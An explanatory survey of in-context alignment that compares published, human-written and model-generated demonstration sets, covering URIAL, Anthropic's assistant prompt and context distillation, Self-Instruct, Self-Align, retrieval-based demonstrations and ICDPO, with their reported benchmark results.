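# Choosing Example Conversations to Align Language Models in Context: Published Examples and Model-Generated Ones

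## What a demonstration set is and where its examples come from

In-context alignment means getting a language model to behave as a helpful and safe assistant by placing example conversations in its prompt. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change. Each example, called a *demonstration*, pairs a query with the response the model should imitate. The demonstrations in a prompt, together with their order and the template that holds them, form a *demonstration set*. People can write the examples themselves, take them from earlier papers and datasets, or generate them with a model.

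Builders mostly apply in-context alignment to *base models*, language models trained only to predict text. An *aligned model* is a base model that has been trained further as an assistant. That training usually starts with instruction fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses, and often continues with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which shifts the model towards answers that people prefer. In-context alignment skips both stages, so it takes little compute to try on very large models. It also lets one set of weights serve as several styles of assistant at once, since only the prompt differs.

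### What a base model does with a bare question

Suppose a user types "How do I get candle wax out of a tablecloth?" into a base model. The model might continue with "How do I get red wine out of a carpet? How do I get ink out of a shirt?" *In-Context Alignment* (Han, 2023) attributes this behaviour to the training data, since many web pages list related questions without answering them. According to *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), base models commonly repeat the question, add more questions, give background to the question, or answer it in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

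Demonstrations change which text is likely to come next. If the prompt contains three questions, each with a complete and polite answer, the most natural text after a fourth question is a fourth answer.

Some evidence suggests that the base model needs little more than this. Lin and colleagues took an aligned Llama-2 model's responses to 1,000 queries and checked how the corresponding base model ranked each token (a word or part of one). The base model ranked the aligned model's token first in 77.7% of positions and among its top three in 92.2%. The disagreements were mostly over words of style and caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry". The measurement slightly favors the base model, because at every position it received the aligned model's own text up to that point. The result shows that a base model can continue a good answer, but not whether it would have started one. Demonstrations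 have to get the model to start its answer well.

After answering, a base model tends to continue the prompt's pattern by writing the next user's question, so Han's software ends the response as soon as the model produces the label that opens a new question.

### The formula

Adapting to examples in a prompt without any change of weights is called in-context learning (ICL), and in-context alignment is one use of it. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning*, write it as

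ŷ ~ p(ŷ | d₁, d₂, …, dₖ, x)

Here x is the new query and ŷ is the model's response. There are k demonstrations, and each one, dᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), pairs an example query with its response. The probabilities that the model assigns to possible responses are written p, the vertical bar means "given", and ~ means "drawn from". In practice the model draws the response one token at a time, adding each token to the text before it picks the next. If the builder also writes general rules for the assistant, they usually go before d₁.

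In Han's version of the formula, r ~ π_θ(R(p; D), p), the model π_θ with weights θ generates a response r to a new query p. R is a search program that picks the demonstrations most relevant to the query from a pool of candidates, D, so each query can have its own demonstration set. A fixed set takes less computation because the computer can process the shared opening of the prompt once and store the result.

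### How the experiments score answers

A question about candle wax has many good answers, so a program cannot score a response by comparing it with an answer key. Most of the experiments instead use an *LLM judge*, a language model that scores answers or picks the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of cases, while the experts agreed with each other in 81%. LLM judges do have biases, such as a preference for longer answers. *FairJudge* (2026) still presents them as a practical way to evaluate models.

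Three benchmarks recur:

- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions in eight categories, among them writing, maths and coding. Each question has a follow-up, which makes two turns. The judge gives each turn a score from 1 to 10. In the original tests the base model LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61 and GPT-4 averaged 8.99.
- Just-eval-instruct, from Lin and colleagues, has 1,000 instructions and a scale of 1 to 5. The judge rates 800 ordinary instructions for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, and 200 harmful or adversarial ones for safety.
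- AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. The judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the result is a win rate, where 50% means parity.

The AlpacaEval win rate needs a correction for length. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one GPT-4 model scored from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending only on whether its prompt asked for brevity or detail. The paper fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. Setting the difference in length to zero narrowed the same model's range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

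### What the builder chooses

In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much the examples contribute by testing parts of a prompt separately. They used URIAL, a published prompt with written rules and three examples in a fixed style, and tested base Llama-2 models on 200 items from just-eval-instruct. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.91 with a bare query, 2.60 with only a template around the query, 3.25 with the template and the rules, and 4.28 with the three examples and only plain labels. The 70-billion-parameter model scored at most 3.81 without examples.

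Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, found that the size of that gap depends a lot on the decoding settings, which govern how the model picks each token. When they had Mistral-7B-v0.2 always take the most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, it scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench with no examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. Han, who sampled more randomly, saw the win rate of a Llama-2 model against an older OpenAI model rise from 11.4% to 78.4% with about nine examples. Some of that rise may reflect how poorly a base model performs under random sampling when it has no examples. Random sampling can't fully explain the gap, since Huang and colleagues also took the most likely token each time and still found a wide one. But a demonstration set's score is hard to interpret unless the same model has also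 been run without the set, on the same settings. All of these models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than current ones.

With that caution, the builder has five things to settle.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the queries or the responses in URIAL's three example pairs matter more. In their test on the first turn of MT-Bench, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 with no demonstrations, 6.99 with the intact pairs, 6.94 with only the responses, and 5.90 with only the queries. Moving each response to the wrong query lowered the score to 5.04. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the responses, as long as they aren't paired with the wrong queries. If that holds generally, who wrote the responses should matter more than who wrote the queries.

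Every example takes up space in the prompt, which limits how many a set can include. URIAL's prompt, including its rules, is 543 tokens long with one example, 1,011 with three and 2,026 with eight. Han used a Llama-2 model that could read 4,096 tokens and set aside 3,000 of them for examples. Newer models have room for hundreds of examples, but Zhao and colleagues saw the gains level off somewhere between 10 and 30.

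Han placed the most relevant example last, next to the new query. Kweon and colleagues treat ordering as a research problem separate from selection.

Han's template labels the parts "Question:" and "Here's an example answer:", while URIAL's uses Markdown headings. The choice of template seems to matter little. When Huang and colleagues swapped one template for another, the average score changed by at most 0.06. Layout mattered more once Zhao and colleagues added two-turn conversations to the prompt. A line separating these from the single-turn examples raised Mistral's second-turn score from 5.88 to 6.31, though the first-turn score fell from 7.46 to 7.20.

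The two studies appear to disagree about whether adding written rules to the examples makes a difference. Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL's rules made no clear difference on MT-Bench. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, adding the rules raised the 7-billion-parameter model's safety score from 4.17 to 5.00 and lowered its helpfulness score from 4.36 to 4.25. The choice of benchmark probably explains the disagreement, since MT-Bench largely leaves out safety, as Zheng and colleagues acknowledge.

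### Where the examples come from

The *provenance* of a demonstration is who wrote the query, who wrote the response, and who selected the pair. The text can range from entirely human-written to entirely model-written. The table shows five points on that range for the candle wax question, all with invented wording.

| Origin | Author of the query | Author of the response | The response |
|---|---|---|---|
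| Researchers' own example | A researcher | The same researcher | "Let the wax harden and scrape it off. Then lay brown paper over the stain and press it with a warm iron." |
| Published pair, reused | A forum user | Another forum user | "brown paper and a warm iron, works every time. not on silk though" |
| Published query, model's answer | A forum user | A model | "Certainly! Here are some steps: 1. Harden the wax with ice. 2. Scrape it off with a blunt knife. 3. Wash the cloth in warm water." |
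| Human text, restyled by a model | A forum user | Another forum user, then a model | "Happy to help! Lay brown paper over the wax and press it with a warm iron. Avoid this method on silk." |
| Wholly self-generated | The model that will receive the prompt | The same model | To its own query, "How can I remove wax from linen?": "Put the linen in the freezer, then peel off the wax." |

In a finished prompt, the model's answer and the restyled answer look much alike, both cheerful and tidy. But the restyled answer keeps the forum user's method and the warning about silk, while the advice in the other answer, including any mistakes, came from the model. A reader can't tell from the text where the advice came from, so the builder has to record it.

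Researchers often pair published queries with a model's answers. Han took 9,716 opening prompts from Open Assistant, an open collection of conversations, and had GPT-3.5-turbo answer each one, partly to make the style more consistent than in the original replies. Huang and colleagues kept URIAL's three queries and had GPT-4 write new responses.

*Self-generated* is narrower than *model-generated* and applies only when the same model writes the examples and is later prompted with them. A stronger model that writes examples for a weaker one can put into the prompt knowledge or habits that the weaker model lacks, while a model that writes its own examples gets no such help.

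A model can help select examples even when it wrote none of them. Han's search program chose the examples for each query. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidate examples and kept those that got the highest scores from an LLM judge. A set of human-written text chosen this way would still partly reflect a model's preferences.

A *published example* is one that somebody released earlier and a builder now reuses, whether a person or a model wrote it. People easily confuse "published" with "human-written" because the best-known early collections had human authors. Huang and colleagues trained models on published datasets of both kinds: LIMA, with 1,000 samples that people created, and a version of Alpaca, with more than 50,000 that GPT-4 generated. A model also wrote SkillMix, the published collection of 4,000 examples from which Zhao and colleagues drew most of their demonstrations.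 If a researcher writes three new examples, they are human-written but not yet published.

Whether an example counts as published also depends on when it is used. URIAL's three examples were new when Lin and colleagues put them together in 2023, but they were already published when Huang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues used them unchanged in 2024.

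## Small hand-written seed sets: Anthropic's assistant prompt, Self-Instruct and Self-Align

Before Lin and colleagues developed URIAL, three other groups had each written a small set of examples by hand, called a *seed set*, and had a model build on it. Researchers at Anthropic wrote fourteen conversations, used them as a prompt, and then trained the prompt's effect into a model's weights. Self-Instruct used GPT-3 to expand 175 tasks into more than 52,000. Self-Align used sixteen rules and five demonstrations to guide a base model in answering questions it had generated itself.

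The three projects date from 2021 to 2023, and newer methods have replaced them. But their seeds are short and public, so readers can easily compare what people wrote with what the models produced.

### Fourteen invented conversations

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, wanted to know how far a prompt alone could make a base model helpful, honest and harmless. Two of them, Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, wrote about 4,600 words of example dialogue, split into fourteen conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They wrote the conversations ad hoc before the team had built any tests, so they couldn't have tailored them to raise the test scores.

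The full prompt, which the GitHub user jareddk posted, opens by describing an assistant that is polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and that doesn't let caution get in the way of being useful. In the conversations, people ask about salting spaghetti water, a physics abstract, nested Python dictionaries, a friend's unruly child and three weeks of tingling in one hand.

The assistant's manner varies much less than the topics. It often asks what the person means before it answers. When someone asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, it suggests looking it up, then gives its best recollection and asks the person to check. After quoting a Yeats poem, it says it may have misremembered it.

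Humans wrote almost all of this text from scratch, except for the physics abstract and two poems, which they pasted in. The text contains a few mistakes, such as one parent's false claim that Thomas Jefferson wrote most of the US Constitution, which the assistant doesn't correct.

None of the conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. The closest is one in which it declines to say whether women should be housewives.

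### What the prompt changed

The team wrote about 200 test items on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and other behavior. Each item paired a better response with a worse one, and the team measured which one the model favored. The prompt raised accuracy, and it helped larger models more, up to the largest, which had 52 billion parameters. Harmlessness also improved, even though the prompt's conversations contain no refusals of harmful requests. Askell and colleagues took this as a form of generalization.

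They also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which larger models tend to do worse. Here the conversations helped the largest models only slightly. A prompt made of TruthfulQA's own examples helped much more, so examples close to the test seem to work much better than general ones.

Paid workers then chatted with pairs of models and picked the more helpful and honest response, about 6,000 times in total. They preferred responses from the model prompted with one conversation to those from the model prompted with all fourteen in 47% of comparisons at 52 billion parameters and 44% at 13 billion. The other thirteen conversations may have added little, or the workers may have missed the difference, since they preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time.

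To measure toxicity, Askell and colleagues gave the models 1,000 sentence openings, half of them labeled toxic, and scored the continuations with an automatic detector. Toxicity rose with model size in the plain models, and the prompt reduced it most in the largest ones. But the prompted models saw each opening inside a request for a non-toxic completion, while the plain models saw only the opening. Some of the drop, possibly a lot of it, may come from that request rather than the prompt.

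Small models wrote worse code with the prompt, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters wrote better code.

### Training the prompt into the weights

A 4,600-word prompt takes up space in the context window that the conversation could use, so Askell and colleagues looked for a way to keep the prompt's effect without including its text.

Fine-tuning a model on the conversations teaches it something slightly different from putting them in its prompt. For example, a model with the numbers from 1 to 63 in its prompt predicts 64 next. If it is fine-tuned on that list instead, it learns that texts tend to begin 1, 2, 3, which doesn't lead it to predict 64 at the start of a new text.

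Their alternative, *context distillation*, trains the model to predict text as though the prompt were there. It minimizes

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt and X is some other text. The original model, p₀, is given the prompt, but the model in training, p_θ, is not. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p_θ's predictions are from p₀'s, and is zero when they match.

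The team placed the fourteen conversations in front of other text, half of it ordinary training text and half questions and answers from the website Stack Exchange. For each token, they saved the 52-billion-parameter model's 50 most likely candidates with their probabilities, and grouped all other tokens into a 51st category. The team then trained models of every size to match these predictions without the prompt, so all but the largest were learning from a stronger model rather than from themselves.

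Workers preferred the full prompt to the distilled version only about 53% of the time. On the 200 test items, context distillation did better than plain fine-tuning on the conversations, but the gap was much smaller when both kinds of model also got a short prompt.

Askell and colleagues doubted that prompting could fully align a model. They worried that a model would imitate an honest-seeming character without being honest about its own abilities, such as by implying that it could book a flight. In the election conversation, for example, the writers invented the assistant's hazy memory, so it isn't evidence of what the model knows. The team also found it somewhat ironic that their models scored best on honesty while still making things up in conversation.

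### Self-Instruct: from 175 tasks to 52,445

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used hand-written examples to get a model to write more examples, as data for instruction fine-tuning. The model was the base version of GPT-3. The authors and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each with an instruction and one worked instance. Generation then went as follows:

1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two that GPT-3 wrote in earlier rounds. It lists them as Tasks 1 to 8, and GPT-3 continues the list from Task 9.
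2. GPT-3 sorts each new instruction into classification (choosing from a few fixed labels) or anything else, with 31 seed instructions as examples.
3. GPT-3 writes an input, where the task needs one, and an output. For classification it picks the label first. Otherwise the inputs lean towards one label: for a task about detecting grammar errors, GPT-3 mostly wrote correct sentences.
4. A program removes bad or repetitive items and adds the remaining instructions to the pool.

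The two model-written tasks in each prompt are included for variety. By the end, the human seeds make up well under 1% of the pool, but they still fill three quarters of every prompt.

The main check on repetition compares wording using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words and the texts have m and n words, the score is usually calculated as 2L / (m + n). A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there.

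Suppose the pool contains "Explain how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth" and GPT-3 generates "Explain how to get red wine out of a tablecloth". Each instruction has ten words, and they share eight in the same order ("explain how to get" and "out of a tablecloth"). The score is 2 × 8 / (10 + 10) = 0.8, so the program rejects the new instruction.

Next GPT-3 generates "Describe a way of removing wax from table linen", which has nine words. It shares "a", "of" and "wax" with the first instruction, but in the opposite order, so L is only 1. The score is 2 × 1 / (10 + 9) ≈ 0.11, so the filter accepts this rewording of the wax question after rejecting a new question about wine. The filter also compares only instructions, so 52,000 differently worded tasks could all have answers in the same tone.

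Generation cost about $600 and produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. One of the authors checked 200 instructions, with one instance each:

| What the author checked | Share valid |
|---|---|
| The instruction describes a real task | 92% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% |
| The output is correct and acceptable | 58% |
| All of these at once | 54% |

Wang and colleagues argued that even faulty items can teach a model the right format. This is more plausible for a training set of thousands of items than for a short prompt. If 54% of items are valid, three drawn at random would all be valid only about 16% of the time.

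Training GPT-3 on the set raised its ROUGE-L score against reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 (out of 100) on 119 unfamiliar tasks. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human annotations, scored 40.8. Gains on a second test, of 252 everyday instructions, almost leveled off after 16,000 generated instructions, but better answers still helped. The model did 10% better on this test when it was trained on outputs that a later InstructGPT model had rewritten. This fits what Zhao and colleagues later saw in prompts, where most of the benefit came from the responses.

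### Self-Align: rules with worked examples

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, set out to align a base model without using answers from an aligned one such as ChatGPT. They used fewer than 300 lines of human input: 195 seed prompts, sixteen principles and five demonstrations. The seed prompts included the 175 from Self-Instruct, which had already been published.

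The base model, LLaMA-65b, first generated about 367,000 queries. It then generated answers using a prompt that contained the principles and demonstrations, about 1,800 tokens in total. The principles are short rules on topics like ethics, candor, step-by-step reasoning and out-of-date knowledge.

Each demonstration includes "internal thoughts" between the query and the response. In one, the user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. In its thoughts, the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021, so rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge) apply. Its response begins "As an AI language model", explains that it can't predict the answer, and introduces a bulleted list with "However, I can give you the following information". The model can copy this procedure of working out which rules a question calls for and then answering accordingly.

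Sun and colleagues filtered out low-quality responses, leaving 258,878 pairs, and trained LLaMA-65b on them with the principles, demonstrations and thoughts removed. Like context distillation, this training preserves the prompt's effect without the prompt's text, but it uses finished answers rather than token probabilities.

The resulting assistant, Dromedary, tended to answer too briefly, so the team prompted it to be more talkative, collected 358,777 longer answers, and trained the base model again on those. The longer answers were better by most measures, but accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness fell from 0.85 to 0.83. The base model had scored 0.77 before any of this training, and ChatGPT scored 0.87.

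When Dromedary had two example conversations in its prompt, GPT-4 judged it better than Alpaca and an older OpenAI model but worse than ChatGPT and Vicuna. Vicuna is a LLaMA model trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. Sun and colleagues did not report testing the principles and the demonstrations separately, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

### How a seed's topics and style carry over

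Topics carry over because the model continues the list it sees. Wang and colleagues say that coding tasks in the prompt make new coding tasks more likely. If five of the 175 seeds were about cooking, about 16% of prompts with six randomly drawn seeds would contain at least one of them. A subject with no seeds turns up only when the model introduces it.

Sun and colleagues worked around this by writing twenty types of question that a model can't answer or is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events. LLaMA-65b then generated topics for each type and queries on those topics. These queries more often triggered the rules on reciting knowledge and giving balanced perspectives, while the ordinary queries more often triggered the rules on reasoning and creativity.

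Style carries over even more visibly. When a user asks how to get into someone else's online accounts, Dromedary's reply opens with "As an AI language model", followed by a statement that it can't give instructions, then "However, I can offer the following information" and a numbered list. This matches the demonstration about the president almost word for word, though the subject is unrelated. The refusal is sensible, but the same frame appears when a user asks whether Asians can be trusted, where it introduces a list of poll figures about Americans' attitudes. The older OpenAI model's answer was simply that trust depends on the individual.

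The opening phrase also resembles ChatGPT's stock wording at the time. If the researchers picked it up from ChatGPT, even a hand-written example can carry a model's style.

For Dromedary-2, Sun and colleagues rewrote the demonstrations so that answers moved from the general to the specific and back. They could then leave out the extra training on longer answers, though their switch to a newer base model, Llama-2, may also have helped.

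### What replaced these systems

After self-generated data, researchers mainly turned to text from stronger models. The results above had already suggested that this would help, since rewritten outputs improved Self-Instruct and Vicuna beat Dromedary. Published collections such as SkillMix now contain answers from far better models than GPT-3.

Another successor, *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023), used web documents written by people as the answers. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a small seed set, then had it write an instruction that each document could answer. The model then picked the best pairs for further training. After two rounds, their LLaMA model ranked first on the Alpaca leaderboard among LLaMA-based models not trained on a stronger model's outputs.

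The approaches differ a good deal in provenance:

| Work | Author of the queries | Author of the responses | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | Two researchers | The same two researchers | None beyond the writing |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-3, from human seeds | GPT-3 | Overlap filter and simple rules |
| Sun and colleagues | LLaMA-65b, from human seeds | LLaMA-65b, with human principles and demonstrations | Filter for low quality |
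| Li and colleagues | A fine-tuned LLaMA model | People writing for the web | The same model |

*SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning a model from a written specification of how it should behave, cites Self-Align as a predecessor.

### How alike model-written text is

According to *PRISM* (2026), models trained as assistants concentrate on a small set of familiar answers, an effect known as mode collapse. An aligned model asked to write fifty examples may therefore repeat the same few many times.

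In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are, using 100 open-ended questions and 50 answers per question from each of 25 models. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and compared the embeddings on a scale where 1 means the same direction. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. Using several models to write a demonstration set may therefore add less variety than expected.

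Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that these similarity scores are hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with scores for answers to unrelated questions, which are close to 0.1. But two answers to the same question are alike in subject and format even when their ideas differ. For example, a metaphor comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief are both short sentences about time.

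Schaeffer and colleagues found that such pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8. Among all pairs of answers to the same question, the share above 0.8 was two to three times as high. The sameness is therefore real, but smaller than the original comparison suggested. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* accepts part of this point and describes the unrelated pairs as only a reference for the scale.

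The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of answers, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In 750 answers from 15 newer models, Schaeffer and colleagues found the river in 80.5%, the weaver in 13.6%, and a long tail of rarer images. Time also drew some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics they tried. Still, the models do produce unusual answers, so someone collecting examples can look for them.

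Neither group knows how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but left out the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions. Anyone who now pays crowdworkers to write demonstrations faces the same problem.

### Getting more variety from a model

*Verbalized sampling* is a recent attempt to avoid mode collapse by changing the prompt. The user asks the model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes mode collapse partly to typicality bias, which is human raters' preference for familiar text.

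Most of the benefit of verbalized sampling may come from writing the answers in one list, where the earlier answers are in the model's context, rather than from giving probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for many answers at once. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage with the plain request and 87.2% when it also had to give probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. The original verbalized sampling prompt, which goes in the system prompt, beat a plain request placed there but did worse than a plain request in the user's message.

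Rewording the request also helps somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, including one that cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised embedding-based measures of variety. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that fitted a clear category fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, which gives rare ideas less weight, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 with the poet prompt, a difference that could be due to chance. As with Self-Instruct's filter, the problem is that new wording is much easier to get and measure than new ideas.

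*PRISM* goes further by training the model to let users increase the variety of its responses on demand. In maths and coding, this preserved a wider range of solutions during reinforcement learning.

Using an LLM judge to pick the final examples can undo these gains. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of 750 answers and compared the average ratings with scores from several LLM judges. Agreement dropped markedly among answers that people rated about equally good. A judge choosing between two good demonstrations may therefore keep discarding one kind that people would rate about as highly as the other.

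## Retrieving published questions paired with a model's answers

A model that writes both the queries and the responses for its examples tends to repeat itself. Han avoided repetitive queries by drawing examples from 9,716 queries that volunteers had written for Open Assistant. The answers came from GPT-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

Han wanted answers with a more consistent style and weaker multi-turn patterns than the original replies, which came from longer conversations. A reply that asks what the tablecloth is made of works well in a conversation, but as a demonstration it might teach the model to answer every question with a question.

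### How the search works

*Contriever*, a general-purpose search model, turned every query in the pool into an embedding. It did the same with each new query and looked for the closest matches. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) gives a general formula for this kind of search:

C(x) = TopK s(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the new query, xᵢ is a query in the pool, and s is their similarity score. TopK returns the K pairs with the highest scores. In Han's version, K varies because the program works down the ranking, skips any pair longer than 500 tokens, and stops when the next pair would exceed the 3,000-token budget. It then reverses the order so that the closest match comes last.

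Embeddings can find matches that word overlap misses. Self-Instruct's filter would score two wordings of the candle wax question at only 0.11, but a good embedding model should place them close together.

The search compares only the questions, so a bad answer to a similar question ranks as high as a good one. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes the same limitation for agents, where the candidate examples come with solutions but the new task doesn't, so a search based on the task can't take the solutions into account.

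### What relevance added

Han tested the method on 300 queries from LIMA, with five responses to each. GPT-4 compared every response with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Llama-2-13B won 11.4% of comparisons with no examples, 62.9% with an average of 10.8 random examples, and 78.4% with an average of 9.4 retrieved ones. Adding random examples therefore raised the win rate by 51.5 percentage points, and choosing relevant ones raised it by another 15.5.

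Some of those 15.5 points may come from the length of the examples. Fewer retrieved examples than random ones fit into the same 3,000 tokens, so the retrieved ones were probably longer. Longer examples may lead to longer answers, which LLM judges tend to prefer.

With retrieved examples, the base model did slightly better than the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat (75.3%), which Meta had trained as an assistant, but worse than the 13-billion-parameter version (84.1%). The older LLaMA-13B scored only 36.7%. It had room for just 3.2 examples on average, so it's unclear whether the weaker model or the smaller set of examples caused the low score.

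The examples don't have to match the query closely. One test query asked for a poem to help the user remember the first ten elements of the periodic table. The five closest matches were a question about the boiling points of elements and four requests for poems, on subjects such as an angry banana and the concept of infinity. Llama-2-13B still wrote a rhyming poem about the elements in one of its answers, though in another it only listed them.

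### Mixed examples and mixed refusals

In another test query, the user asked the model to "roast" them brutally, with swearing. Han sampled four responses from each model and published one success and one failure. In the success, Llama-2-13B said it wasn't allowed to swear and offered to help with something else. In the failure, it called the user stupid and told them to go back to their mother's basement. The 70-billion-parameter model also refused in one response and was far more abusive in another.

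The five closest matches help to explain this:

| Retrieved query | GPT-3.5-turbo's answer |
|---|---|
| Tell a dirty joke | Refusal |
| List the materials and steps for cursing a person | Refusal |
| Pretend to be a cat and only meow | Ordinary answer |
| Suggest six species for a fictional character | Ordinary answer |
| Act as a Linux terminal | Ordinary answer |

Han suspected that the model sometimes refused and sometimes complied because its examples did both. The matches look superficial. The last three queries contain "I want you to", as the roast request does, and the second seems to be about witchcraft rather than swearing. A search for similar wording can therefore place harmless requests and their cheerful, compliant answers beside a request that the builder wants the model to refuse.

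This explanation is plausible but untested. Han didn't rerun the query with only the refusals in the prompt, and random sampling alone can produce different answers to the same prompt. Han suggested that a larger pool with finer distinctions might fix the problem.

### The missing human answers

Han left testing the original Open Assistant replies for future work, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-3.5-turbo's answers made better demonstrations than the human ones. It shows that these queries and answers work as demonstrations, and that relevant pairs work better than random ones.

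Guanaco-13B, a model fine-tuned on about 9,000 Open Assistant examples, won 76.9% of comparisons, close to the 78.4% for retrieved examples. This result doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote the answers, because Guanaco also started from the older LLaMA and learned by changing its weights.

The choice of judge adds another uncertainty. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo both come from OpenAI, and a judge might favor a style it shares with the examples. A test of the human replies would need to check for this, since the model's answers could otherwise score higher just because their style resembles the judge's.

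### ICDPO: scoring the candidate answers

Song, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO*, also retrieved examples by similarity, but had the model produce several answers and choose among them. Their method, ICDPO, works as follows:

1. A program picks demonstrations d, two by default, from a pool.
2. The model writes three candidate responses to the query x with the demonstrations in its prompt.
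3. The model computes the probability of each candidate y with and without the demonstrations, which gives the score S = log p(y | d, x) − log p(y | x).
4. The program returns the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose a full, polite answer has a log-probability of −60 without the demonstrations and −40 with them, while a curt answer goes from −35 to −30. The polite answer scores 20 and the curt one 5. ICDPO returns the polite answer because the demonstrations raised its log-probability more, even though the curt answer is more likely both with and without them.

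The formula comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of fine-tuning a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. RLHF looks for a model that earns a high reward r, a number that is higher for better answers, without drifting too far from the original model p₀. For the model p* that balances these aims best,

r(x, y) = β log( p*(y | x) / p₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and Z(x) depends only on the query. It is therefore the same for every candidate answer, and ranking the candidates by reward gives the same order as ranking them by the log ratio. ICDPO uses the model with demonstrations as p* and the bare model as p₀. That is a bold substitution, since two examples are unlikely to produce the ideal model. Still, when Song and colleagues compared rankings with GPT-4's, S did much better than the probability with demonstrations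 alone.

They ran most of their tests on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published collection of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored the answers with a separate reward model. The table gives average scores in arbitrary units, where higher is better.

| Demonstrations | Answer returned | LLaMA-7B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only one generated | −37 | −31 | −12 |
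| Original HH-RLHF responses, random | Best of three by S | −20 | −16 | −12 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo responses, random | Best of three by S | 20 | 54 | 53 |
| Llama-2-chat responses, random | Only one generated | 19 | 55 | 64 |
| Llama-2-chat responses, random | Best of three by S | 26 | 62 | 69 |
| Llama-2-chat responses, retrieved | Best of three by S | 50 | 68 | 71 |

The demonstrations account for most of the improvement, and scoring adds 5 to 7 points. A version of S that compares good demonstrations with deliberately bad ones, instead of with no demonstrations, adds another 1 to 3 points.

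Earlier Anthropic models wrote the original responses, and people only picked the better of each pair, so the responses' poor performance isn't evidence against human writing.

GPT-3.5-turbo's answers made worse demonstrations than Llama-2-chat's, even though the reward model scored them higher (90 against 84). Song and colleagues think the base models learn more easily from text close to what they would generate. Llama-2-chat's answers were indeed easier for all three base models to predict. This explanation remains a guess because only two sources were compared, but it raises the possibility that Han would have got better results with another model's answers.

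Retrieval added about 25 points for LLaMA, 6 for Llama-2 and 2 for Mistral. The search first uses BM25, a word-matching program, to compare the ends of the conversations, where the model will continue writing, and keeps 20 candidates. An embedding model then ranks those by meaning. Neither stage measures the quality of an example's response, so the builder controls quality only by choosing which model writes the responses.

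### Best-of-Better-N: retrieving by reward

In *Best-of-Better-N*, Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026) retrieve examples that are relevant to the query and also have a high reward. Their method extends *best-of-N* sampling, which *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines as generating N responses, scoring each with a reward model, and returning the one with the highest score. Each extra response takes more computation and brings a smaller gain.

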